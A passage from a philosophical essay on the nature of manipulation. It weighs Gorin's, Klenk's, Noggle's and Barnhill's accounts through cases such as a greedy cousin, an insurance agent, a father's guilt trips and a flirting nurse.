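Subverting someone's reason might mean disturbing their thinking, for instance by frightening the public before proposing a security law. But Gorin describes a doctor who wants a very old patient to stop asking for a treatment he has no intention of giving her. He tells her truthfully that 10 per cent of patients don't survive it, when he could as truthfully have said that 90 per cent do, and she decides against it. He hasn't disturbed her thinking, only exploited a bias that was already there. So perhaps subverting someone's reason means stopping it from helping her pursue her own ends in the light of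 what she believes. This covers the doctor but not James, because Jacques's suicide is rational given what he believes and values.

### What Jacques does not know about James

The previous section suggested that some victims of manipulation are deceived mainly about the speaker. Jacques presumably thinks, wrongly, that James cares about the truth or about him. In a similar case from Gorin's working draft *Reasons and the Wrongness of Manipulation*, Carlos tells his boss that her reorganisation of the company was brilliant. He thinks so, but he would have said it anyway, because he has had a bad performance review and wants her to like him. Gorin says that Carlos deceives her only about what he is doing, and proposes a norm of transparency. James certainly violates this norm, which forbids hiding one's intentions when they bear on the other person's interests.

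James's arguments, however, don't seem to depend on a false belief about James in the way that Iago's lie depended on Othello's false belief about Iago. Jacques would have found the same arguments just as convincing in an anonymous pamphlet. Had he known about the inheritance, he might have refused to listen or checked each step more suspiciously, but checking would have led him to the same conclusion. Even if James admitted everything, Jacques, being scrupulous, might reply that his cousin's greed has no bearing on whether God exists, and follow the argument to the end.

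The candid James may still be manipulating him, though some people will feel that the word no longer fits. Openness doesn't generally excuse a manipulator. Gorin imagines two colleagues competing for a promotion, one of them a recovering alcoholic. The other drinks in front of her, offers her drinks and praises drunkenness, making no secret of why, until she relapses and loses the job. If that is manipulation, James's secrecy can't be all that makes him a manipulator.

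Klenk raises a different objection to this sort of reply when he discusses the politician who gives voters good environmental arguments without caring about the environment. He argues that if we say her voters have broken a norm against acting on disingenuous influence, we come close to defining manipulation as getting people to break a norm against being manipulated. This is a fair complaint about a norm worded that way. It doesn't apply to the simpler claim that Jacques has a false belief about James, because we can describe that belief without mentioning manipulation. The trouble with the simpler claim is that the false belief has so little effect.

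### Persuaded into atheism, manipulated into suicide

Another reply is that James rationally persuades Jacques from a wicked motive, and doesn't manipulate him. Gorin suspects that people are drawn to this reply because they assume that manipulation is wrong and rational persuasion innocent, so that nothing could be both. But the reply doesn't need that assumption. If I truthfully tell a killer where his victim is hiding, I do something monstrous without manipulating him, and James's conduct could be monstrous in the same way. An example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the reply some independent support. Someone keeps offering rational arguments to a person who has every right to decide for herself and has made clear that she doesn't want them. He influences her too much, but he doesn't seem to manipulate her.

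However, it sounds right to say that James manipulated Jacques into killing himself, and much less right to say that he manipulated him into atheism. People are usually manipulated *into* something, and we should ask what that is before looking for a fault in it. Perhaps James persuaded Jacques that there is no God and, by doing so, manipulated him into suicide.

The objective theorist might instead locate the fault in Jacques's desire to die, or in his decision to act on it. Gorin anticipates this reply and treats it sympathetically. James gave Jacques a reason that explains his suicide, but arguably not one that justifies it. Perhaps a life without God can have meaning, or perhaps suicide is the wrong response to a meaningless life. On this view, the function of reason is to guide people towards what they really have reason to do, and James has stopped Jacques's reason from doing that.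 Claudia Mills's account, on which manipulators pass off bad reasons as good, needs a small amendment to cover this case, because James never claimed that God's non-existence was a reason for suicide. He exploited Jacques's existing belief that it was.

This reply is not available on Noggle's 1996 ideal, which requires a desire to match what the person believes he has most reason to do. Jacques's desire to die matches exactly, so only a theorist who holds that good desires depend on the reasons a person actually has can call it faulty. She also has to mention James's intentions, because a lecturer who knows nothing of Jacques's views about the meaning of life might convince him with the same arguments and leave him with the same desire without manipulating him. As in the case of the friend who honestly mistook another woman for Desdemona, a fault in the target is not enough for manipulation.

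I don't think either drawback is very serious. Most objective theorists will want to assess desires by real reasons anyway, and hardly anyone thinks people manipulate each other entirely by accident.

### An insurer who wants fewer claims

The best test is a case in which both the belief and the act are good. Helen is a sixty-year-old smoker who thinks it is too late for quitting to do her any good. Her life insurance pays out only if she dies before seventy-five. An agent of the insurer gives her sound arguments that quitting would still help a great deal. She checks his figures, sees that he is right and quits because she wants to live longer. The agent cares how long she lives only because he wants his company to pay fewer claims.

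Helen's belief is now true, she reasoned well, she wants something good for her, and she acts for the right reason, so an objective theorist can no longer say that the fault lies in the act. The theorist can appeal to the agent's motive again, but Helen may know who sent him. If he posed as a volunteer for a health charity, and she accepted his figures only because she thought he had nothing to gain, he would be influencing her through a false belief, and the objective view could call that manipulation. But Helen checked the figures, so her acceptance of them doesn't rest only on what she thinks he has to gain.

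The remaining reply is that the agent merely persuaded Helen, which seems plainly true here, though it looked like an evasion in James's case. I doubt that many people would be inclined to say that he manipulated her into giving up smoking. Yet he is as cynical as James. Both chose good arguments because they would work, and neither cared about the person he was talking to. If cynicism were enough for manipulation, the two cases should strike us the same way, but they don't. The most obvious difference is that James needed his cousin to make a terrible mistake. Comparing the cases therefore gives some support to the objective view, but it isn't conclusive, because James also meant harm and the agent did not.

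Gorin rests his final argument on two cases of his own in which the target goes right, not on James. In "Trust Me", I plan to tell you an outrageous lie in two months. To make sure you believe it, I spend the two months giving you sensible advice and sound arguments, and criticising other people when they lie. Then I have to leave the country for good and never tell the lie. In "Global Warming", a candidate called Green cares only about cutting emissions, which would not win her the election. She adopts whatever other policies are popular, argues for them persuasively, wins, and then pursues the emissions policies, which most of her voters oppose. Gorin adds that the popular policies may be the objectively correct ones. He concludes that people can do what they have good reason to do, for that reason, and still have been manipulated into it.

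An objective theorist can find a fault in both cases if she looks for it in what the influencer was after. Suppose that during the two months you take a good job on my advice. It would be strange to say that I manipulated you into taking the job. I manipulated you into trusting me. Gorin says that you had good reason to trust me, since the lie was never going to come. That is true of those two months, but you probably also came to think of me as honest, when I was preparing to deceive you. Green's voters were right about the popular policies. If they voted for her in the belief that she cared about those policies, they were wrong about her, much as Jones's voters were wrong about him.

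The test gives different results for Klenk's environmental politician depending on what she does in office. If she abandons the environment, her voters were wrong about what they were voting for. If she keeps her promises because she wants to win again, they got what they had reason to want, and she starts to resemble Helen's insurance agent. The case is persuasive partly because Klenk doesn't specify which she would do.

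### Influence that does not track reasons

Gorin concludes instead that we should look for the wrong of manipulation in how the influence comes about, not in what it produces, because a cynic will use good reasons whenever they work best. In a 2018 definition quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he calls manipulation "a process of influence that deliberately fails to track reasons".

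The working draft explains Gorin's idea by comparing a manipulator with an honest persuader. If an honest persuader notices halfway through that her argument is unsound, she will normally stop, even if you haven't noticed and are going along with it, because she wants you to be convinced for the right reasons. A manipulator would carry on. When the manipulator's target does something sensible anyway, Gorin calls it "normative luck".

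He distinguishes three ways of failing to track reasons. Some manipulators, probably including James, want the target to do something they don't believe she has good reason to do. Others want her to do something she does have reason to do, but they want it for a different reason. The liar in "Trust Me" is one of these, and Helen's agent seems to be another. The third group, paternalists, want her to do something because she has reason to do it, but they choose their methods only for their effect. For example, a doctor might frame the odds of an operation so that his patient will pick the option that is best for her.

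One attraction of this theory is that it counts James as a manipulator whether or not his cousin's suicide was a mistake, because James would have used bad arguments just as readily. But "track" can mean two things, and the insurance agent tracks Helen's reasons in only one of these senses. In the ordinary sense, one thing tracks another if it would have been different had the other been different. The agent tracks Helen's reasons quite well in this sense, because if stopping did smokers of sixty no good, it would save his company nothing and he would not have approached her. James would have gone ahead even if God existed, since he only needed Jacques to stop believing in God. Gorin, however, requires the influencer to be moved by the target's reasons independently of his other aims. The agent isn't, so he counts as a manipulator.

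We could instead use the ordinary sense, which gives the verdict that seems right about both men. But suppose the insurer pays the agent for every smoker who stops, whether or not stopping helps them. He would now make the same visit even if smoking were harmless. He still brings Helen sound arguments and she still checks them, and to me he seems no more manipulative than before. It also isn't luck that she ends up doing what she has reason to do, because she would have noticed if his figures had been wrong. If the process of influence includes her own thinking, it tracks reasons, whatever the agent's motives are.

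The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises a further problem. There are many kinds of reasons (objective and subjective, moral and prudential), and the definition doesn't specify which of them a manipulator fails to track. James's arguments tracked good reasons for atheism, bad reasons for suicide, and what Jacques took to be excellent reasons for both. Gorin admits in the draft that he has no general account of a reason-tracking process, and that a failure to track reasons might distinguish manipulation from rational persuasion without being what makes manipulation wrong. The second admission matters for Helen's case because the draft ends with a principle on which influence that doesn't track reasons is wrong, unless something outweighs it, whenever the other person can respond to reasons. Helen can, so on this principle the agent did her some wrong, though it is hard to think what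 she would complain of.

### Careless influence

Klenk also looks to the influencer, but he asks about the choice of method. In Klenk's *(Online) Manipulation*, someone acts manipulatively if and only if

1. he aims for another person to do, think or feel something by means of some method, and
2. he disregards whether the method reveals to her whatever reasons she may have for doing, thinking or feeling it.

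A typical manipulator would have chosen the method even if it had revealed no reasons, though he need not have thought about this consciously. James satisfies both conditions. He used arguments because Jacques listens to them, and he would have used hypnosis if it had been quicker.

On this account, it doesn't matter whether the influencer cares if the other person has good reasons, and Klenk considers this an advantage over Gorin's approach. Klenk gives the example of a marketer who puts up a poster describing the real benefits of a new medicine. She isn't manipulating the people who walk past, even if she doesn't care about their ends, as long as she wanted the poster to show them their reasons. A parent who cares deeply about his small child's good, but says whatever will get her into the bath, does manipulate her on this account.

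It follows that the insurance agent manipulates Helen if he would have been equally content to frighten her with lies. Klenk accepts such consequences. He grants that a great many economic exchanges will count as manipulative, because sellers seldom aim to reveal the buyer's reasons, and finds this tolerable because he doesn't use "manipulation" as a term of criticism. He is free to use the word this way, but the case against the objective view depended on our finding it natural to say that people can manipulate each other into faultless states. If the word applies to much of ordinary commerce, we learn less about what the objective theorist was trying to explain from the fact that it applies to Helen's agent.

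One might say that the agent was only ready to manipulate Helen and never had to, just as a man who would steal bread if he couldn't afford it, but pays for it, has not stolen anything. Klenk would presumably reply that what the agent actually did was careless. He compares the manipulator with the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's bullshitter, who talks without caring whether what he says is true, and who is bullshitting even when it is true. The comparison helps locate the disagreement. You can bullshit someone into a true belief, though you can't deceive her into one, and Klenk thinks manipulation is closer to bullshit than to deception.

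The two views may also be less opposed than this suggests. Klenk says that his account covers manipulative action, not what it is to be manipulated. On the reading that gave it most trouble, the objective view is about successful manipulation. So we could say that the agent acts manipulatively in Klenk's sense but Helen has not been manipulated.

### A barrister and a bored teacher

A barrister would argue either side of a case, depending on who hired her. Suppose she defends an innocent man, gives the jury sound arguments, and wins. She was not moved by the reasons for acquitting him, since she would have tried as hard to convict him. Gorin's draft therefore seems to put her in the same category as the insurance agent. If she privately thinks her client is guilty, but truthfully tells the jury that the evidence is too weak to convict, she may fare worse, because she seeks a verdict she doesn't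 believe in. Some theorists might welcome this. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the political theorist Keith Dowding holds that persuaders in an ideal democracy should not appeal to reasons they do not accept themselves. But he is writing about democratic debate. In court, another barrister will argue the opposite and the jury knows that both are paid, so the trial as a whole may track reasons quite well even though neither barrister does.

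Klenk's account does better because it distinguishes between barristers with different motives. One uses only arguments that bear on the case because she thinks a jury should decide on the evidence. She is indifferent to the verdict but cares how the jury reaches it, so on this account she isn't manipulative. Another would happily make the jury weep over her client's children if she thought it would work, so she counts as manipulative.

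The second barrister might appear before a strict judge who stops her whenever she strays from the evidence. In one version of his account, Klenk asks whether the influencer would have chosen a different method if this one had not revealed reasons. The barrister passes this test, but only because the judge would not have allowed a method that did not reveal reasons. Klenk notices a similar difficulty. He imagines that you can influence Mr Spock, the logical officer from *Star Trek*, only by sending him written proofs, which cannot fail to reveal reasons. He thinks you could still manipulate Spock, so he adds a second condition, that the chosen method would in fact reveal reasons. But proofs meet that condition too, so it is unclear how it helps.

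A later formulation avoids the problem. In *Rethinking Manipulation*, Klenk replaces "carelessness" with "indifference", because the old word suggested that manipulators are lazy, when many of them plan carefully. The test is now whether the aim of revealing reasons explains the speaker's choice of means. The barrister chooses hers because the judge is strict, so she counts as manipulative even though she gives the jury only proper arguments about the evidence.

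A harder case still is the bored teacher, who explains chemistry accurately for his salary and doesn't mind whether anyone understands it. If he only wants to get to the end of the lesson, he isn't trying to get his pupils to believe anything, so he doesn't meet Klenk's first condition. But suppose his pay depends on their exam results. Then he wants them to believe what is in the textbook, and he explains the reasons for it because pupils who know the reasons remember more. He would switch to a jingle if jingles worked better. He now meets both conditions, so on Klenk's account he manipulates his pupils by teaching them chemistry. The word "deliberately" in Gorin's 2018 definition might exclude him, since he isn't trying to avoid anyone's reasons. But his motives are like those of the liar in "Trust Me", who also gave sound explanations for the sake of something else.

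Both theories could require less of persuaders. Many bored teachers would correct a mistake on the blackboard even after the whole class had contentedly copied it down, simply because getting it right is part of the job. Gorin's honest persuader does the same when she finds a flaw in her argument, and this takes no love of chemistry or of children. If a theory required only this habit, most teachers and the more scrupulous barrister would not count as manipulators, but James still would. So would the teacher who would just as readily use the jingle and would leave the mistake uncorrected. On the objective view, even he has not manipulated anyone, so long as there was no mistake and his pupils have learned some chemistry and the reasons for it.

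## A father who makes his daughter feel guilt she deserves

James and the insurance agent both influenced someone by changing their beliefs. Trickery accounts also have to cover influence on emotions, and the guilt trip is probably the most familiar kind. Barnhill gives two examples with a father, Mike, and his daughter, Janice. In the first, Janice has booked a holiday in Brazil, and Mike spends a weekend telling her that her parents will be sick with fear while she is in such a dangerous country. She feels very guilty and cancels the trip. In the second, Janice has embezzled money from her employer, and Mike spends the weekend telling her that she did wrong and should give it back. She feels very guilty and returns it. Barnhill judges that Mike manipulates Janice in the first case but not in the second.

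The obvious explanation is that embezzlers ought to feel guilty and holidaymakers ought not. Barnhill instead judges both cases by the influencer's standard. She asks us to suppose that Mike thinks Janice's guilt about the holiday is excessive (he actually minds the expense) and her guilt about the embezzled money is appropriate. Mike is right about what Janice deserves in both examples, so the pair can't show whether the facts matter or his opinion of them does.

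To separate the two, we need examples in which Mike is wrong. He might be a timid man who sincerely believes that a daughter who frightens her parents should feel terrible about it. Or Janice might have embezzled money while Mike thinks that stealing from a large company harms nobody and that only a fool would feel guilty about it. He wants her to return the money because he works there too, and an audit would expose a fraud of his own. If we apply the objective view only to the emotion Janice ends up with, we get the following verdicts.

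| What Janice did | What Mike thinks of her guilt | Objective view | Influencer's standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Booked a holiday | She doesn't deserve it | Manipulation | Manipulation |
| Booked a holiday | She deserves it | Manipulation | Not manipulation |
| Embezzled money | She doesn't deserve it | Not manipulation | Manipulation |
| Embezzled money | She deserves it | Not manipulation | Not manipulation |

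The timid father is a milder version of the sincere racist and raises the same problem for the influencer's standard. The fraudulent father raises a problem for the objective view. Janice feels the guilt she ought to feel and does what she ought to do, but her father has spent all weekend trying to make her feel guilty with reproaches he thinks are nonsense. Many people would say that he manipulated her.

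Mike might also have no opinion about whether embezzling is wrong, because he never asks himself. He needs the money back and knows that his daughter has a conscience. This father escapes both standards, since he isn't trying to lead Janice away from anything he considers ideal. Noggle must therefore distinguish between a father who thinks the guilt is nonsense and one who has never thought about it, even if they say the same things for the same purpose. Janice would presumably have much the same complaint against both.

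An objective theorist can't rely on saying that Janice fails to see what her father is doing because, as Barnhill points out, people often know that someone is giving them a guilt trip, and feel guilty and give in anyway. The theorist can instead say that Janice is wrong about what Mike thinks. If she feels guilty because she believes he is ashamed of her, his influence works through a false belief, as Iago's lie did. To set this reply aside, we can suppose that Mike expresses no disapproval. He only tells her, truthfully, that the company dismissed a junior clerk when the money went missing, and she works out the rest herself.

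### What guilt has to fit

Philosophers call an emotion fitting when it presents its object accurately. Fear presents something as dangerous, so it doesn't fit a harmless spider. Guilt presents the person who feels it as having done wrong. It would be the wrong kind of emotion if Janice had lost the money through an innocent mistake, because she would have reason only for regret. Guilt can also have the wrong strength. If she had taken a box of pens, she might deserve a little guilt, but not as much as someone who caused a clerk to lose her job.

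Justin D'Arms and Daniel Jacobson argued in 2000 that moral philosophers confuse an emotion's fittingness with its moral propriety. As Yao recounts, they said that anyone who infers one directly from the other may be committing a "moralistic fallacy". In *Rational Sentimentalism* they apply the distinction to amusement. A racist joke may be funny, in which case amusement fits it, although there are moral reasons not to be amused. A virtuous person may not laugh at the joke, so we can't find out which emotions fit by asking what a virtuous person would feel. An emotion's usefulness is separate from both its fittingness and its moral propriety.

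Suppose Janice has just left hospital after a severe depression. It would be cruel of Mike to bring up the clerk, and the guilt might do her great harm, but the guilt would still fit what she did. Guilt about Brazil might save her money she badly needs, and someone might even admire her for being so considerate of her parents. But if she did nothing wrong by booking a holiday, that guilt doesn't fit.

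Because of this distinction, a defender of the objective view can't call Janice's guilt in the embezzlement case faulty on the ground that Mike profits from it or that he was unkind to cause it. But the distinction also helps her, because people often call a guilt trip harmless when they mean that it did some good. Suppose a mother makes her grown-up son feel like a murderer for not telephoning, and he then telephones more often and is glad of it. The guilt was useful to everyone, but it was wildly out of proportion, so the objective theorist can still say that his mother manipulated him.

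Yao argues that some moral assessments of emotions don't commit the moralistic fallacy, and guilt is unusual anyway because whether it fits depends on a moral fact. If Janice did nothing wrong, we can infer that her guilt doesn't fit. The mistake would be to infer this from the fact that Mike was wrong to make her feel guilty, or that she would do better not to feel it.

A more basic disagreement is about whether fit is objective at all. In *Affective Engagement*, Pál-Wallin rejects the view that emotions fit by representing things accurately. He treats emotions as ways in which people express what they care about and are committed to, so whether an emotion fits depends on the person's whole outlook. On this view, if Janice cares nothing for honesty or for the clerk, guilt may not fit her, even though she took the money. An objective theorist who accepted this would have to say that a sincere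 father who talked her into feeling guilty had put her in a faulty state. The theorist could still deny that fit depends on anyone's opinion, because Janice and Mike can both be wrong about what Janice cares about, but could no longer tell whether guilt fits just from what Janice did. The rest of this section assumes the more common view that guilt fits people who have done wrong.

### More guilt than she deserves

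A guilt trip may leave someone with a faulty emotion even when she has done wrong. A sincere father will stop when Janice feels as guilty as she should, but a father who only wants the money returned will stop when she returns it. If she is stubborn, he may have to make her feel far guiltier than she deserves, and if she is very tender-hearted, she may return the money before she feels guilty enough. He will leave her with the right amount of guilt only if that happens to be the amount it takes to make her return the money.

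Barnhill says that guilt trips exploit weaknesses such as low self-esteem, a tendency to feel excessive guilt, and tender-heartedness. If she is right, people who give guilt trips often target those who will feel too much guilt. The objective theorist can then call many guilt trips over real offences manipulative solely because the guilt is excessive.

An emotion of the right strength can also take up too much attention. In Noggle's example, Hansel and Gretel take turns choosing where to have dinner. On Gretel's turn, she wants Lebanese food, but Hansel sulks because he wants Chinese. He tries to make his disappointment count for more than it should when the choice is hers, but he doesn't change her beliefs, since she already knew what he wanted. Similarly, Janice's guilt might be no greater than she deserves, yet leave her unable to think about anything else, including whether to see a lawyer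 before she writes to her employer. If Mike wants her too upset to ask why he is in a hurry, the objective theorist can point to a fault in her attention.

Patricia Greenspan has a different explanation of what is wrong with using guilt this way. She observes that a manipulator can exploit almost any virtue. For instance, a student who can't cope with a course may get a conscientious teacher to take responsibility for it. The teacher may see what the student is doing and approve of the conscientiousness that makes him give in. Greenspan thinks he can still complain that the student has set unfair terms for their dealings by taking more than a fair share of control over the teacher's choices.

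Her explanation would cover some manipulation into faultless states, since the terms can be unfair even if the person responds to them as she should. But it isn't clear that it covers Janice. The teacher feels responsible for something that may not be his fault, which an objective theorist can also criticise, whereas Janice feels responsible for something that is her fault. Mike has some control over when she thinks about it, but he didn't create the obligation she now finds so hard to ignore.

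Suppose Mike tells only the truth about the clerk, and Janice feels exactly as guilty as she should. She remembers to ring a lawyer, and she returns the money because it isn't hers. She may later be disgusted to learn why her father brought the subject up. But if she says he manipulated her into feeling guilty, he can fairly answer that he only told her what she had done to someone. He is like the agent who gave Helen sound reasons to stop smoking, and the objective theorist can deny that he manipulated anyone without seeming evasive. The objector needs a case where the guilt clearly comes about in the wrong way.

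### Guilt from a gramophone

Suppose Janice knows she took the money and feels no guilt. Mike doesn't mention the theft. He keeps her up late for two nights, and on the third he plays the hymn from her grandmother's funeral. She is exhausted and miserable, and a letter from the company is on the table. Her misery turns into guilt about the money, and by chance the strength of the guilt exactly fits her offence.

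Janice feels the right emotion about the right thing, to the right degree. She has no false beliefs about what she did, and we can suppose she isn't overlooking anything important. Yet Mike seems to have manipulated her. It would be odd to say he merely persuaded her, because he gave her nothing to think about.

The example uses music because Barnhill doesn't count drugging people as manipulation. She imagines Mike secretly giving Janice ecstasy so that she will agree not to go to Brazil. Manipulation, Barnhill says, has to act on the mind more directly than that, though she admits that "directly" is imprecise. Keeping someone awake may be closer to drugging her, so a reader who shares Barnhill's doubts can leave out the late nights and suppose that the father uses only the hymn.

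We also need to know what the hymn did. Perhaps Janice had been avoiding the thought of the money, and the hymn only put her in a mood to face it. Similarly, a student might need coffee to stay awake through a proof, but she accepts the theorem because of the proof. If so, Janice feels guilty because of what she did, and the case is no harder than the one about the clerk. To find out, we can replace the letter with a ticket to Brazil and ask whether she would have felt just as guilty about the holiday. If she would have, her guilt had nothing to do with whether she had done wrong, and this is the version the objector needs.

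Greenspan describes an administrator who works in a similar way. He brings up serious business just before you have to teach a class, and he acts so agitated that you become agitated too. Usually the business could wait, so your agitation doesn't fit, and an objective theorist can say so. But suppose the business really is urgent this time. Your agitation now fits, although his manner caused it and would have caused it over something trivial too. Greenspan thinks the administrator wrongs you even if you have learned to see through him and discount the agitation when you decide, because he has still brought a distraction into your thinking. If so, he wrongs you partly by how he makes you feel, and not only by what he gets you to agree to.

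### Can an emotion have the wrong basis?

A true belief can still be faulty if it lacks warrant, as Othello's did. The objective theorist will want to say that Janice's guilt is also faulty, because it has no proper basis even though it fits what she did. This assumes that emotions, like beliefs, can be well or badly founded.

Dow (2019), in *The Persuasive Use of Emotions*, argues that we should accept something like this if we want to defend emotional persuasion at all. He starts from two claims he finds attractive, that persuaders should convince people on grounds that help to justify the conclusion and that they need not be dispassionate. His example is Sojourner Truth's 1851 speech at a women's convention in Akron, Ohio. She invited her audience to admire the work women did, to be indignant at how unjustly others treated them, and to find their opponents ridiculous. It would be strange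 to say she should have left these appeals out.

Both claims can be true only if the emotions help to justify what the audience comes to believe. Dow says this requires that emotions can be justified and can in turn justify beliefs. An indignant person accepts that someone has done an injustice and can reason from that. Dow finds this view in Aristotle's advice to orators. To make an audience angry, an orator has to know what state angry people are in, whom they get angry with and on what grounds. He then describes his opponent as someone who has given the audience those grounds. Their anger works as an interim conclusion from which they reason to their verdict.

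Dow considers a belief justified when it has the kind of basis that makes it more likely to be true. We could similarly call an emotion well founded when it has the kind of basis that makes it more likely to fit. The news about the clerk gives Janice's guilt such a basis, since it is evidence of the harm she did. The hymn doesn't, because it would sound the same whether or not she had stolen anything. Dow suggests in a note that failing to give people proper grounds explains many, and perhaps all, cases of wrongful manipulation. If he is right, the father does something wrong when he plays the hymn, but not when he tells her about the clerk.

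Someone might object that emotions are more like perceptions than beliefs, since you don't see a clock for a reason and perhaps don't feel guilty for one either. But perceptions can go wrong in a similar way. If you hallucinate a clock on the wall where there happens to be one exactly like it, your experience is accurate, but you aren't seeing the clock. An objective theorist who prefers this model can say that the hymn makes Janice hallucinate her guilt, and that the hallucination happens to match the facts.

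Everyday criticism of emotions weakly supports the same view. When we say "you're only cross because you're hungry", we criticise the cause of someone's anger. But a natural answer is "no, he really was rude to me", and if that is true, we tend to drop the criticism, perhaps because someone who can give that reason is usually angry for that reason by the time she gives it. Similarly, after the hymn ends, Janice may think about what she did and keep feeling guilty because of it. Her guilt would then be well founded, but it wasn't while the hymn was playing, which was when Mike manipulated her.

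The objective theorist may therefore count an emotion's wrong basis as a fault. Whether Janice's guilt is based on her offence is a fact about Janice, whatever Mike thinks. But the theorist then has to examine how an emotion arose as well as whether it fits. She also faces two difficulties that arose in the case of Othello. First, a neighbour who plays the same hymn through the wall leaves Janice with the same guilt, which still isn't based on her offence, but doesn't manipulate her, so the theorist still needs Mike's intention. Second, Janice was hardly closer to the ideal before the hymn, when she felt nothing about a theft that had led to a clerk losing her job.

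### Famine appeals and sad films

Noggle would not agree that the father with the gramophone manipulates Janice, provided the father sincerely thinks she should feel guilty. The father would be like the friend in Noggle's famine example, who vividly describes starving children in Rwanda to make you sad enough to give their suffering its proper weight. Noggle calls this non-rational counselling. Since he doesn't think any technique is manipulative in itself, it shouldn't matter whether the friend uses words or music. He allows that we can criticise a counsellor on other grounds, such as being pushy or cruel.

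Most people will agree with Noggle about the famine, but perhaps for a different reason. The friend's vivid details describe the suffering you are sad about, so they give your sadness a good basis. The verdict would be much less obvious if the friend said nothing about Rwanda beyond its name and used a string quartet to make you sad. The famine is also an easy case for Noggle because it is hard to be too sad about starving children. He describes the friend as aiming at whatever sadness will get you to take the suffering seriously, and that need not be the amount that fits. Someone raising money for a village hall roof, for example, might have to make his neighbours much sadder than the roof warrants.

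Keith Dowding, whose work on the subject includes *Emotional appeals in politics and deliberation* (2018), extends his condition on reasons to emotions, so that persuaders should not appeal to emotions they do not share. The friend meets this further condition if the famine makes him sad too. But an aid worker who has seen so much hunger that she no longer feels anything does not meet it, even if her listeners should be sad and everything she tells them is true.

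Guilt is a worse problem for the condition. Mike can't share Janice's guilt, because he didn't take her employer's money. Taken literally, the condition would rule out an appeal to guilt even by the sincere father in Barnhill's example. The aid worker and the sincere father would both meet a more lenient version, which would require only that the persuader thinks the emotion fits the other person's situation.

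This lenient version is close to the influencer's standard, but it gives a different result for the father who has never considered whether embezzling is wrong. Noggle doesn't count him as a manipulator, because he isn't trying to give Janice guilt that he thinks she doesn't deserve. The lenient condition does, because he has no belief that she deserves it. Anyone who feels that the indifferent father is no better than the fraudulent one has a reason to prefer the lenient condition. But it would also count him as a manipulator when he only tells her the truth about the clerk, which seemed acceptable. It is perhaps better to keep it as Dowding's kind of condition, a standard for good persuaders, since people can fall short of that standard without manipulating anyone.

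The condition also doesn't depend on what an emotion is based on. A demagogue who is as furious as his audience satisfies even the strict version, no matter how little he says to justify their fury. A composer who weeps at her own score shares the audience's sadness, but people may still call the film manipulative.

Barnhill thinks that when people argue about whether a sad film is manipulative, they are arguing about how sad it should make them. Those who call it manipulative think the music or the staged displays of emotion make viewers too sad about the story's events. Those who disagree think viewers feel the right amount of sadness, or that feeling too much is the ideal way to respond to a sad film. Barnhill quotes the critic Richard Brody, who called Lars von Trier's *Antichrist* "cheaply manipulative". She says she finds von Trier's films very sad and disturbing but not manipulative.

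The word "cheaply" suggests that the objection can be to something other than the amount of emotion. A viewer may agree that a child's death in a film calls for every tear she shed, and still resent the director for getting them with a swelling orchestra when he hadn't made her care about the child. Janice makes the same complaint about the hymn. The complaint is weaker against a film, because people buy tickets knowing there will be music, and the music can also draw attention to something that really is sad in the story. But it explains why a viewer might say that a film manipulated her into feeling exactly what she should have felt.

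Barnhill herself seems to make a complaint of this kind about some of Barack Obama's "Yes We Can" speeches. She thought they were manipulative because they were hollow and contained nothing that warranted the hope they inspired. Most of her friends replied that it was appropriate to be so hopeful, and a few said that unwarranted hope wasn't a bad thing. But even if Obama deserved the hope, Barnhill could still have been right that the speeches gave no one a reason for it.

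## A nurse who flirts a patient into taking his medicine

A stubborn patient won't take his heart medicine, although it would greatly reduce his risk of another heart attack. A nurse says flirtatiously, "You're not going to make me beg, are you?" He smiles and takes the medicine. Barnhill calls this case "Medicine" and counts it as manipulation, even though the nurse acts in the patient's best interests.

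Here the objective theorist has to account for a good desire. The patient comes to want something he has good reason to want, nobody has told him anything false, and he may well live longer. If the nurse manipulated him, something must be wrong with the state she put him in or with how she did it.

We can assess the patient's act, his desire and the basis of that desire separately. Taking the drug is the right thing to do. Wanting to take it is also good, if a good desire is a desire for what a person has reason to want. But the basis of his desire is a wish to please the nurse, which has no bearing on whether the drug protects his heart.

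Two of Barnhill's other comparisons suggest that the basis on which someone acts matters. If you get someone to go on a date with you by asking in a cute, flirtatious way, you needn't be manipulating them. Finding you charming is a reason to have dinner with you, but hardly a reason to take a drug. Similarly, the smell of warm cookies is an acceptable reason to buy cookies but a poor reason to buy a house. Barnhill thinks a bakery doesn't manipulate passers-by when it puts warm cookies in an open window, but that you do manipulate house-hunters if you bake cookies before they arrive.

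An objective theorist can therefore treat the patient's desire like guilt that has an unrelated cause. He wants the right thing, but not because of what makes it worth wanting. He might have swallowed a vitamin pill just as readily if she had offered it the same way. As in the earlier cases, the theorist also has to appeal to the nurse's intention, since a man might take his pills to please a nurse who hasn't noticed that he likes her, and she wouldn't be manipulating him.

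However, a patient might be stubborn because he has thought about the drug and believes it is useless, or because he hates being told what to do, even though he knows he ought to take it. In the second case, the joke lets him give in without losing face. He may still be taking the drug for the sake of his heart, with the flirting only removing an obstacle, so an objective theorist can reasonably deny that the nurse manipulated him.

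### Doing right against one's own judgement

Noggle's 1996 ideal is that a desire should match what the person believes he has most reason to do. Suppose the first patient thinks the drug will make him feel sick for nothing, and that no smile is worth that, but he takes it anyway. His desire to take it conflicts with his judgement, so Noggle can call it faulty even though he needs the drug. For the man who knew he should take it, the desire is not faulty by this ideal, because the nurse has brought it into line with his belief.

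This partly answers Gorin's objection that Noggle overlooks paternalistic manipulation, where the manipulator believes the other person has good reason to do what she is getting him to do. The nurse believes this about the first patient. But she also knows he disagrees, so she can knowingly move his desire away from the ideal while getting him to do something she thinks sensible. Gorin's objection applies to the second patient, if one thinks she manipulates him too.

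Noggle's ideal looks less attractive when applied to Mark Twain's Huckleberry Finn. Huck is travelling down the Mississippi with Jim, who has escaped from slavery. Huck has grown up believing that helping Jim is stealing from his owner, and he sets off in a canoe to report Jim. Jim calls after him that Huck is the best friend he has ever had. When two armed men ask whether the man on the raft is white or black, Huck says he is white. He thinks he has done wrong and blames his own weakness.

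Huck's desire to protect Jim is faulty by Noggle's ideal, because Huck believes he has most reason to hand Jim over. Yet most readers think that desire is the best thing about Huck. The philosopher Nomy Arpaly argues that Huck deserves moral credit because he is responding to Jim's humanity, even though he doesn't see this as a moral reason.

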